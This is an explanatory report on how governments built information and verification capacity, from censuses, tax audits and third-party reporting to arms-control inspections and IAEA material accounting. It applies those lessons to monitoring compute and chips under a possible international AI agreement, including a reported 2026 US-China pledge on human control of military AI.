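# Monitoring, verification and data-sharing for international AI agreements: what institutions lack and how it could be built

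## How governments learned to count, tax and audit

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would place limits or duties on how states, and companies in their territory, build and use AI systems. It would need monitoring, the continuing collection of information about an activity, and verification, the use of that information, inspections and other evidence to judge whether declarations are true and states are following the rules. Governments routinely do both at home. A tax office, for example, can verify a worker's return against the employer's payroll report only because earlier officials built a register of taxpayers, required employers to report and hired auditors. Political scientists use the term *information capacity* for a government's ability to collect, check and use reliable facts about what it governs. International bodies have little of this capacity,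 and the history of how states acquired theirs shows what it takes to build.

### The basic tools

*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016) traces rulers' counts of their people from Babylon around 3800 BC through inventories such as the Domesday Book, which William the Conqueror ordered in England in 1085. A modern census, by contrast, covers everyone in a defined territory, records each person separately, takes place within a short window and recurs at regular intervals, and the law obliges people to answer. The paper treats Sweden's census of 1749 as the first in a populous country, though it notes that the census drew on parish registers rather than door-to-door visits. A government can use a census to estimate how many soldiers a district could supply and where its taxpayers live. Censuses have also served people who distrusted governments. The United States began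 its census in 1790 to share out seats in Congress, and many supporters of the early British census hoped the figures would guard against official corruption.

A census gives totals for one moment, so officials cannot use it to find out where a particular person lives five years later. Registers fill that gap. STANCE's *Information Capacity Dataset Codebook* (2019), from a research programme at Lund University in Sweden, defines a civil register as a record of events such as births, marriages and deaths, and a population register as a permanently updated record of every person in the territory. A state can use the civil register to establish someone's age and the population register to find them. A land cadastre lists and maps parcels of land with their owners, size and usually value, so that officials can tax the land and courts can settle who owns it. A statistical office turns such records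 into comparable figures, often in a yearbook.

All of these tools collect statements, which can be wrong. In an audit, an official picks a tax return or a set of accounts and compares it with bank records, receipts or the property itself. National audit offices check the government's own spending in the same way.

### Measuring information capacity

Brambor and colleagues measured the tools that states use to gather information. Scholars more often judge a state's strength by results such as tax revenue, which makes it hard to say what produced those results. The published version of *The Lay of the Land* rates 85 states from 1789 to the present on five components: a reliable census, regular statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a government statistics agency. Under STANCE's scoring rules, a modern census earns 20 points and a census drawn from a live population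 register earns 30. After ten years without a new census, the score drops by one point a year, so a state that held a modern census in 1900 and never held another would have fallen to zero by 1930. The five components are then combined into one index, using the kind of statistical model that examiners use to combine answers to questions of unequal difficulty. The 2016 draft, which covered only censuses, agencies and yearbooks, found a long-run rise in information capacity, with marked differences between countries from the early 1800s onward.

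The index records whether a census took place but not how good it was, as vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer (2023) point out in *No taxation without informational foundation*. Any system built on declarations will share this weakness.

Researchers check the quality of a census by looking at age heaping, the bunching of reported ages at certain final digits. In an accurate count, roughly one person in five should have an age that ends in 0 or 5. Ages bunch at 30, 35 and 40 where people don't know their date of birth because the state issues no birth certificates, or where census-takers work under severe constraints. If two people in five report an age ending in 0 or 5, the count is flawed. The Myers score measures bunching across all ten final digits, and a lower score means more believable ages. Argentina's score fell from 23.71 in the 1869 census to 17.78 in 1895. The political scientists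 Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang have used age data in this way to grade more than 120 countries.

The test is useful because it needs no second source. Careless or invented figures tend to form patterns that true figures do not. But people whom the count missed report no ages, so a census can pass the test and still omit a whole district. Heaping is also not always caused by poor administration. Broadstreet's *State capacity*, a post on a blog about historical political economy, describes research on the American South after the Civil War in which census-takers recorded white residents' ages less accurately in counties with larger Black populations.

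### Counting before taxing

Vom Hau and colleagues argue that states gathered statistics first, and that this information then helped them tax well. A ruler who does not know who owns what has to sell the right to collect taxes to private contractors, or tax goods as they pass through a port. Once the ruler has a census and a cadastre, salaried officials can approach individual households, and taxes on land, wealth and income become practical. The same records also serve conscription and public health, and clerks who have learned to run a census can go on to collect other kinds of data. Economists call the benefits of this reuse economies of scope.

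Their statistical analysis covers the decades from 1980 to 2010, with 40 to 60 countries in most comparisons. They used Lee and Zhang's age-heaping scores to measure information capacity and controlled for income per person, political regime, population density and rugged terrain. Countries that scored one standard deviation better on this measure collected 3.1 percentage points of GDP more in tax, about 1.0 point from direct taxes and 2.1 from indirect ones. They found no such link for revenue from natural resources, which fits the theory because a government can tax an oil well without knowing much about its citizens, but only 22 countries had usable data. They also found no significant link for personal income tax, which fits the theory less well. They suggest that this tax matters little in much of the developing world.

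Regressions like these cannot establish which came first, because most states that were strong in 1980 had been strong for a long time. The study therefore examines the order of events in nineteenth-century Chile and Argentina.

In the 1830s, Chile's census reached only about half of the country's administrative units, and its cadastre listed some 12,000 rural properties. In 1834 the finance minister blamed the state of the revenues partly on "arbitrary and inefficient tax collection", which he attributed to the lack of organised data. The Statistics Office opened provisionally in 1843 and formally in 1847. For years it had a handful of officials in the capital and, from 1855, one in each province; governors and parish priests collected much of the data. By 1854 the census could gather data from every administrative unit within six months. Internal tax revenue, which excludes customs duties,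 grew almost 40-fold between 1840 and 1875. Taxation followed data collection most closely for urban property, which was first included in a new cadastre in 1874 and taxed on its value from 1878. By 1883 that tax and new taxes on inheritance and income were together the third-largest source of revenue. Chile later dropped all three, when nitrate exports made them unnecessary.

Argentina's National Statistics Office began in 1864 with a director, three officials and a concierge, on 0.4% of the interior ministry's budget. The government closed it in 1875 and passed some of its work to other agencies. By then it had published seven volumes of statistics, and officials had used the new trade series to work out how imports responded to different tariffs. Tax revenue rose from 2% of GDP in 1864 to 5% in the early 1870s and 7% by the end of the century. In the 1890s the finance ministry used monthly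 figures on alcohol production and stocks to judge the effect of higher duties.

These two cases are limited evidence. Both countries are among the successes of state-building outside Europe, so they cannot show how often a statistical office leads nowhere. The effect of counting is also hard to isolate, because taxes and statistics grew over the same decades in Chile and trade was booming in both countries. The cases do show that the first steps were cheap, which removes the main reason for thinking that the money had to come first. The practical lesson is to count first, even roughly and with a tiny staff, and to leave rules that depend on fine detail until the count can support them.

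The people being counted strongly influenced the outcome. Landowners in Chile at first feared that figures would lead to taxes. By the late 1860s many had decided that better harvest data would make prices steadier, and their national association began pressing officials to collect more. Landowners around Buenos Aires wanted cadastral maps to secure their title to land. Broadstreet reports a similar bargain in Colombia, where conservative elites accepted the risk of tax in return for protection of their property. Land records multiplied there just as these elites came to fear land reform and expropriation.

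Even groups that helped with a census cooperated only up to a point. Chile's Catholic Church lent its parish records to the occasional census but resisted a permanent civil register, which would have broken its monopoly on registering births, marriages and deaths. Congress received the first bill for a register in 1868 but did not pass one until 1884. Argentine industrialists helped to plan the census of 1895, and historians regard its count of factories as accurate but its data on output and capital as fairly poor. Owners were apparently more willing to report that a factory existed than to disclose details of its business.

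### The price of simple categories

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist and political scientist James Scott gave this field its other key word, *legibility*, meaning the degree to which officials can read a society from their records. He described how states created it with permanent surnames, land surveys and population registers. He also warned that records officials can use from a distance have to leave out most of local life, and that plans that treat the simplified record as the whole truth can do great damage.

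England introduced a window tax in 1696 because officials could count windows from the street, while the value of a house was hard to establish. Owners bricked up windows to lower their tax. Adam Smith objected that a modest country home might have more windows than a London mansion worth fifty times as much. VoxDev's *When taxpayers see unfairness, they may stop paying their tax bill* (2025) describes a modern case in Manaus, a Brazilian city of two million people that divides its properties into 63 sectors and sets one land price for each. As a result, nearly identical houses on opposite sides of a street can get very different tax bills. Payment is about 8% lower on the side with the higher assessments, and the researchers attribute roughly half of that difference to resentment of the unfairness rather than to the size of the bill.

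A rule that bases an AI developer's duties on how much computing power it uses relies on a proxy of this kind, and it invites the same two responses, avoidance and complaint.

### Who files the report

Officials can count windows from outside, but they cannot see income. Modern tax offices therefore use third-party reporting, in which someone else who holds the relevant records reports on the taxpayer. Employers report wages, banks report interest, and many tax authorities now share these reports with their counterparts abroad.

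A Danish experiment gives some idea of how much third-party reporting matters. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) describe how the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The audits showed an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer had reported.

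Danes as a whole evaded so little because third parties reported 95% of all income. Evasion on that 95% was about 0.3% of total income, and evasion on the remaining 5% was about 1.9%, for a total slightly above 2%. The 5% that third parties did not report therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the evasion. These percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the article that Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) later published under the same title describes the two evasion rates only as "close to zero" and "substantial".

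People declared more self-reported income after an audit or a letter threatening one, and letters that stated a higher chance of audit had a larger effect. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of their third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing to correct.

The researchers randomised audits and letters, but not which kinds of income employers and banks had to report, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between, say, a plumber's cash earnings and a clerk's salary. Auditors also miss some hidden income, especially where no outside record exists, so the true gap could be wider than the measured one. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap this large entirely to those other differences. An employer usually gains nothing by under-reporting a salary, and a worker who wants to hide it would need the employer's help. A monitoring system works best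 when it gets its facts from people who hold the records and have no reason to lie about them, and saves its auditors for facts that nobody else can report.

Denmark is an unusually favourable setting, however. *No Taxation Without Administration* (Jensen and Weigel, 2026) argues that third-party information remains out of reach in many developing countries, where much of the economy is informal and leaves few records. It recommends more attention to how tax administrations organise their work and manage their staff, and to whether the public accepts their right to tax. New international bodies are more like the tax offices in those countries than like Denmark's.

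### Names, photographs and penalties

Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, had about 5% of its taxable properties on the tax register when the economist Oyebola Okunogbe began working with the country's revenue authority. In 2014 enumerators went door to door in one district, recording owners' names, measuring buildings and taking photographs. After a long delay caused by the Ebola epidemic, the authority delivered tax notices in 2017 to owners who had never paid. Okunogbe randomly assigned four versions of the notice (*Becoming Legible to the State*, 2021). The first was a generic letter to "Dear Property Owners". The second added the owner's name and a photograph of the property, the third instead added the legal penalties for not paying, and the fourth included both additions.

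Only the combined letter had a detectable effect. Payment was 9.7% among owners who received it, compared with 2.2% among those who received the generic letter. Neither the photograph nor the penalties alone had a detectable effect. The later version of the study, Okunogbe (2025), reports a rise from 2% to over 8%, with the effect lasting into the fourth year and the scheme paying for itself within one year. The sample was small, with 464 owners across the four groups, so the increase reflects payments by only about ten people. The trial could not rule out modest effects from the photograph alone.

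A simple model explains the pattern. Let *p* be the owner's estimate of the chance that the authority has identified her as a non-payer, *q* the chance that it will then enforce the law, *t* the tax and *a* the penalty, both as a share of the property's value. She pays if *pq*(*t* + *a*) > *t*. The average residential bill in Monrovia was $70 a year. Suppose a year's delay adds the maximum penalty of 25% and typical interest of 15%, bringing the debt to $98. Paying now is cheaper only if *pq* exceeds 70/98, or about 0.71. A photograph of her house may push *p* close to 1, but if she puts *q* at 0.2, the expected cost of ignoring the letter is under $20, so she will ignore it. Because the two probabilities multiply, a large increase in one has little effect while the other stays low.

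Okunogbe tested *q* separately in a second trial, on owners who had paid in the past and then stopped. Every notice had the name, the photograph and the penalties. Half of the owners also learned that their property was in the current batch for enforcement, which raised payment by 7 percentage points from a base of 21%. The owners were difficult to find, and the team located only 728 of the 1,382 properties it looked for, although all were already on the tax register.

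An authority that shows people it has identified them, but gives them no reason to expect anything further, changes very little for the money it spends on a database. Well-designed letters also can't replace the institutions behind them. *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation*, a working paper of May 2026, reports a field experiment with two tax authorities and 60,317 firms in Kampala, Uganda. It concludes that light-touch approaches, which are popular because they require no structural reform, were no shortcut to the revenue that real cooperation between agencies could bring in.

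### Chips, compute and training runs

An AI agreement needs something to count, as land officials count parcels. The leading candidate is the AI chip, a specialised processor for training and running AI models.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer system runs the model on huge amounts of text or other data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. A training run is the computation that produces a model or develops it further. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question.

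Both activities use compute, or processing power. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Newer chips are faster, but analysts still use the H100 as a yardstick, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

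A rule of thumb for a common type of model is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips reach 40% of their top speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data, ten thousand H100s would finish in about 17 days and one thousand in almost six months. A list of someone's chips can therefore be used to calculate the most they could have trained in a given period, but not what they actually trained.

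Developers run such jobs in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips with the cabling, cooling and electricity they need. Ten thousand H100s, at around 700 watts each, draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Some developers own their data centres and others rent from cloud providers, companies that sell access to computers. A cloud provider is somewhat like the Danish employer, since it holds records of another party's activity, but its revenue comes from the customer it would be reporting on. The same chips can train a model one week and serve the public with it the next, and a visitor to the data centre could not see the difference.

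## Why international bodies know less than governments

Danish employers report wages to the tax office because Danish law requires it and the state can punish those that refuse. No international body can compel an employer, a bank or a cloud provider in this way. Staff at these bodies rely on what member states choose to tell or show them and on public sources.

### Permission to look

Tax inspectors work under laws that bind firms without their consent, but international inspectors work under treaties, which bind only the states that join them, on terms those states negotiated. Arms control treaties commonly let members leave at a few months' notice. A government with something to hide can stay out, or join after bargaining for weak inspections. Even a cooperative host controls the inspectors' visas, escorts and travel.

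Because access depends on consent, most treaties rely on states to report on themselves. The Danish audits show the risk, since people hid far more of the income that nobody else reported, such as earnings from self-employment. A government that declares its own laboratories or subsidies has a similar opportunity to hide them, and usually nobody may audit it.

Companies often hold records that could disprove a government's claims. Chip makers keep sales ledgers, and power companies keep meter readings. But these firms must report to their own governments, and an international secretariat generally sees the data only if a national ministry collects it and chooses to pass it on. A hostile or badly run ministry can stop the data from reaching the secretariat.

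A stronger treaty could in principle fix all of this, with states consenting to wide inspections and ordering their companies to report abroad. States seldom agree to do so, even when both sides would gain from the agreement those inspections would support.

### When proof of compliance exposes weakness

Two states in an arms race would usually both be better off if they agreed to keep the same balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they don't because inspections thorough enough to show whether a state is complying also reveal its military weaknesses. For example, a team that searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The standard explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state could always dispel that fear by letting the other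 side's inspectors look everywhere.

They set this out in a model with two states. B might arm in secret, and A might watch B and reward its restraint with better terms in their disputes. B will keep the deal if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus the deal creates, which A can use to reward B, *G* is what B gains from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of trying. The first λ on the left is there because success also ends the deal by revealing the weapons to everyone.

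As an invented example, let *S* be 20, *G* 100, *k* 2 and λ 0.1. B then expects to gain 8 and lose 2 + 18τ by cheating, so A needs at least a one-in-three chance of catching B. If B has better engineers and λ is 0.2, the expected gain rises to 18 and the expected loss to 4 + 16τ, so A needs a chance of almost 88%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. By the same logic, a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

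Spies and satellites sometimes detect enough on their own for the two states to make what the paper calls a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open its sites to inspectors. The more it opens, the better A would do in a war or a renewed arms race, and past some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The paper calls this limit on openness the security requirement. Suppose the most intrusive inspections B can safely allow would catch cheating 60% of the time. The states could then make a deal that needs a 33% chance of detection but not one that needs 88%, however large the inspectors' budget. The model implies that the two states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether B was complying.

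The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the account well. The great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of one "from one source or another". Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then have doubted the British guarantee against a German attack.

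The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how governments can reconcile the verification they require with the access they will allow. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. In the second round, it asked for access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The American and Soviet governments knew that this arrangement could miss some violations but judged it good enough.

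The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study, which also include Iraq's dispute with the United States after 1991, account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows the cases matter, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence for the trade-off comes largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can cite security. For example, the paper reports that Soviet leaders eventually decided their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Domestic politics probably deserves more weight than the model gives it. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

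*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the dilemma that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states that want to restrain the military use do not want to lose the civilian one. A large AI data centre is hard to hide and slow to build, but its chips can do civilian work one week and military work the next. A few inspectors might therefore be enough to verify a limit on the number of large data centres, but verifying a limit on what developers train inside them would require access to machines that may also hold commercial or military secrets.

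Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the trade-off. Better sensors reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies are easier to watch from outside. A neutral third party could inspect both sides and reveal only whether each is complying. This works only if both sides trust the third party to report cheating and keep everything else secret, but American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq.

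### How well states report on themselves

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. In place of inspections, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, which now cover matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background document for a UN conference by the four-person BWC Implementation Support Unit, reports that the treaty has 189 parties and no international organisation to implement it.

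By 12 September 2025, 108 parties (57%) had filed that year's report. The previous year's total of 113 was a record. In August 2025 the unit's head, Daniel Feakes, told delegates that only 67 parties had met the April deadline and 35 had never filed a report, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025). He said about 65% of the year's reports were open only to other governments, and reminded delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

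Few governments seem to read the reports. The unit polled the convention's national contact points, and about 60 replied. Of these, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, and only 7%, or about four people, said they looked at them regularly. The respondents came to a workshop in Geneva, so they were probably more engaged than average. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also found little analysis of the reports and doubts about their completeness and accuracy.

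Part of the problem lies inside national governments. Feakes said that many contact points have no legal authority to demand information from the ministries and laboratories that hold it. A government in that position cannot report accurately even if it wants to, and many members of an AI treaty would have the same problem.

Reporting has improved, though, with the number of parties that had never reported falling from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. 63 parties have reported in each of the past six years. Since 2022 the unit has run 55 training events, and in 2024 it opened a simpler online platform. The training went to states that asked for it, so it can't explain all of the improvement, but the trend suggests that some governments were willing to report but lacked the skills.

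The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have struggled to agree on reforms. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they failed to agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). A working group has been discussing verification and other reforms since 2023. In late August 2026 it was still revising its draft report, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes, and it had one more session due that December.

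World Trade Organization (WTO) members are legally required to notify their subsidies, but in recent rounds roughly half had still not filed long after the deadline. Some lack the staff to survey their own ministries. Others are reluctant to give trading partners a list of programmes to challenge, although a notification concedes nothing legally. WTO rules allow one member to report another's omissions, as the United States did in 2011 when it listed some 200 programmes that China had not notified. Such third-party reporting requires a rival with enough analysts to read another country's budgets and decrees.

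States that join the United Nations human rights treaties send periodic reports to committees of independent experts. A 2012 review by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights found that only 16% of the reports due in the previous two years had arrived on time, and later UN counts have still found most states behind on at least one report. The committees already have a backlog, which would be far worse if every state reported on time. Unlike the biological weapons unit, however, the committees also receive accounts from campaign groups and lawyers of what a government has left out, which members can use to question officials.

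A filing rate shows what share of governments submitted a report. Like the index of information capacity, it does not measure quality. An AI agreement that relied on annual reports could reach a filing rate of 90% without its members knowing whether the reports were true.

### Accounts that have to balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the most developed system for verifying what states declare. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under its safeguards. Plant operators measure the material and keep the accounts, and a national authority sends reports to the IAEA. Inspectors compare those reports with the plant's books, measure samples, and check seals and cameras left on earlier visits.

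Each plant regularly stops to count everything it holds. The resulting physical inventory listing gives the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains. Inspectors use it to calculate a material balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg. It should end the year with 120 kg. If the count finds 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may have been slightly off. Inspectors compare the gap with the error they expect from the plant's instruments. A gap of 3 kg needs an explanation if the expected error is half a kilogram, but means little if it is 5 kg.

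The IAEA's benchmark for the smallest loss inspectors should be able to detect is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under its timeliness goals, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before anyone could use it in a bomb.

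Accounting for nuclear material is weakest at the largest plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% leaves an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely on cameras, seals and a permanent presence.

The larger gap in nuclear safeguards is undeclared material. A state can keep accurate records at every declared plant while it enriches uranium somewhere else. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states that accept it to declare more of their nuclear activities and open more sites to inspectors. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also keep their military material outside the system and offer only selected civilian facilities for inspection. An AI agreement modelled on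 this system would exempt the United States and China, the two countries whose conduct matters most.

### Factory visits and a network of sensors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover an industry with thousands of legitimate plants. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts report to a national authority, which passes the figures to the technical secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The secretariat checks declarations and sends inspectors. Companies are a useful third party because they rarely have a stake in their government's weapons policy, but their reports still go through the government whose compliance the secretariat is supposed to judge.

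Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) closely watched the destruction of declared weapons until the United States eliminated the last declared stockpile in 2023. They watch civilian plants much less closely. In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among several thousand eligible sites, so an average plant could go more than a decade between visits. Inspections can miss small-scale production, undeclared sites and whatever happens after the inspectors leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, but no state used this power in the first 25 years.

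The inspections were tolerable because governments and chemical firms had prepared for them. During the negotiations, they held trial visits at working plants and learned what an inspector would need to see and which secrets were at risk. AI developers and governments could hold similar trial visits long before they have a treaty to sign.

Monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 begins with sensors rather than a declaration. The treaty's network is planned to have 321 stations worldwide, most of which are now running. They record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency waves in the atmosphere, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host countries operate the stations, and the data go to a centre in Vienna, where analysts publish lists of events. Each government then decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The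 network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, but it can miss explosions that are very small or take place in large underground cavities that muffle the shock.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. As a result, there is still no right to inspect the site of a suspected test, although the treaty's monitoring sensors already work. A group of scientists in Geneva began planning the exchange of seismic data in 1976 and ran international trials long before diplomats agreed on a text. An AI agreement could also start with the measuring system, but it would lack an equally distinctive signal. Few other events shake the ground the way a nuclear explosion does, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model draws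 power and gives off heat much like any other.

### Banks that report on foreigners

The closest international equivalent of the Danish employer is a bank that reports under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part. A bank works out where each customer is resident for tax and reports the balance and income of foreign customers' accounts to its own country's tax office. Once a year, that office sends the data to the customer's home country, whose officials can compare it with the customer's tax return.

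The OECD never receives the account data. A related body, the Global Forum, reviews whether each jurisdiction has passed the necessary laws and enforces them on its banks. International staff can therefore check that the system is running without holding millions of private records, but they have no direct way to notice when a particular bank has left someone out.

Banks, like cloud providers, earn fees from the customers they would report on, so they had reason to resist reporting. American pressure did much to change their minds. A 2010 US law threatened a 30% withholding tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that would not report their American customers. Once banks had built systems to comply, other governments asked for reports on their own taxpayers. The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and relies on its own agreements, under which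 it gives its partners less information than it receives. Foreigners can still hide money there, or in property and other assets that the original standard did not cover.

Similar leverage may exist for AI, because a few companies in a few countries supply most of the world's advanced chips. The bank case suggests that threatening to withhold something valuable can produce third-party reports quickly, but that the country making the threat will be tempted to exempt itself.

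### Trying the nuclear tools on AI

Krawec asks which of the IAEA's methods could work for AI. She leaves aside whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an idea commentators have often dismissed on the grounds that the technologies and the role of states differ too much. She lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, looks for an equivalent of each for model development and for computing hardware, and considers how feasible each equivalent is technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could begin. She concentrates on three tools, which she rates high, medium and low.

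A database of public information gets the high rating. The IAEA's version searches the web twice a day for news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts assigned to certain countries then confirm or discard the items, which takes them five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a similar database of model releases, patents and chip shipments without asking any government or company for permission.

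Voluntary reporting gets the medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often than once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests they add incident reports, detailed results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and notices of outside audits. She thinks the prospect of stricter laws might persuade them.

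An AI version of the physical inventory listing received the low rating. It would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound in principle but not yet feasible, because it needs a central authority with the power to demand such a list.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of feasibility, and the tools rated more feasible tend to be the ones that could prove less. A public database contains only what companies have announced and outsiders have noticed, so a careful violator would leave few traces in it. Voluntary reports have the same weakness as the biological weapons reports, and companies can stop publishing them whenever disclosure becomes awkward. Only the inventory gives inspectors a figure to test. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does when it compares states' reports with inspectors' findings and public information.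 A cheap database is more useful once there are declarations to check against it.

An inventory of chips would in some ways be easier to check than one of plutonium. Chips come in whole units, whereas some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, so a missing chip is not a measurement error. But a plutonium inventory can also reveal misuse, because plutonium used in a bomb is no longer in the store. A chip inventory would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the chips would still be in their racks.

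The timeliness goals don't transfer easily either. The training run described earlier would take about 17 days on 10,000 H100s and almost six months on 1,000. An annual inspection could miss both runs. A monthly one would probably catch the run on the smaller cluster, but the run on the larger cluster could start and finish between visits. An AI agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity, stated as a number of chips over a period of time, and checks would have to become more frequent as clusters grew or chips got faster.

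### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency gave a more general account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

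VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). By 28 November, neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. In contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024, about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, both governments' written accounts of the meeting mentioned it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time.

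A public promise can have value without verification, for example by giving officers on each side an argument against automating a decision. But this promise is among the hardest to verify, because the evidence lies inside military command systems that neither country would show the other, and no bank or supplier holds a copy. Satellite images can show a missile launch, but not who approved it or whether that person did more than accept a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. A written list of those decisions would be a modest start and would give each government specific points to ask the other about.

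## Deciding what states must report

The Shenzhen promise set a goal, human involvement in major military operations, but did not specify what either government would have to show the other. Five days after that meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues on AI safety between Chinese and Western experts, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses methods of verifying them.

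### From a goal to a claim

A claim is checkable if both sides can agree in advance on what evidence would prove it false. "We develop AI responsibly" fails this test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests that claims about computations could pass it. The report describes the central problem as showing credibly that a state applies agreed rules to its computations. A computation runs on particular chips for a particular time, so negotiators can write yes-or-no rules about it. The report estimates that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after five years of serious effort. It expects limited success for AI-enabled weapons even then. These are expert judgements rather than test results, though the report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions.

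An essay in War on the Rocks, a security policy website, assumes that the United States and China share the goal of reducing strategic surprise. The rule serving this goal requires each country to declare in advance any training run above a set size on certain chips, and to let the other monitor it. A government could then claim, for example, "Between 1 January and 31 March, the 10,000 AI chips at site A carried out no undeclared training run above 10²⁵ FLOP." An inspector would know from this which chips, dates and amount of computation to check.

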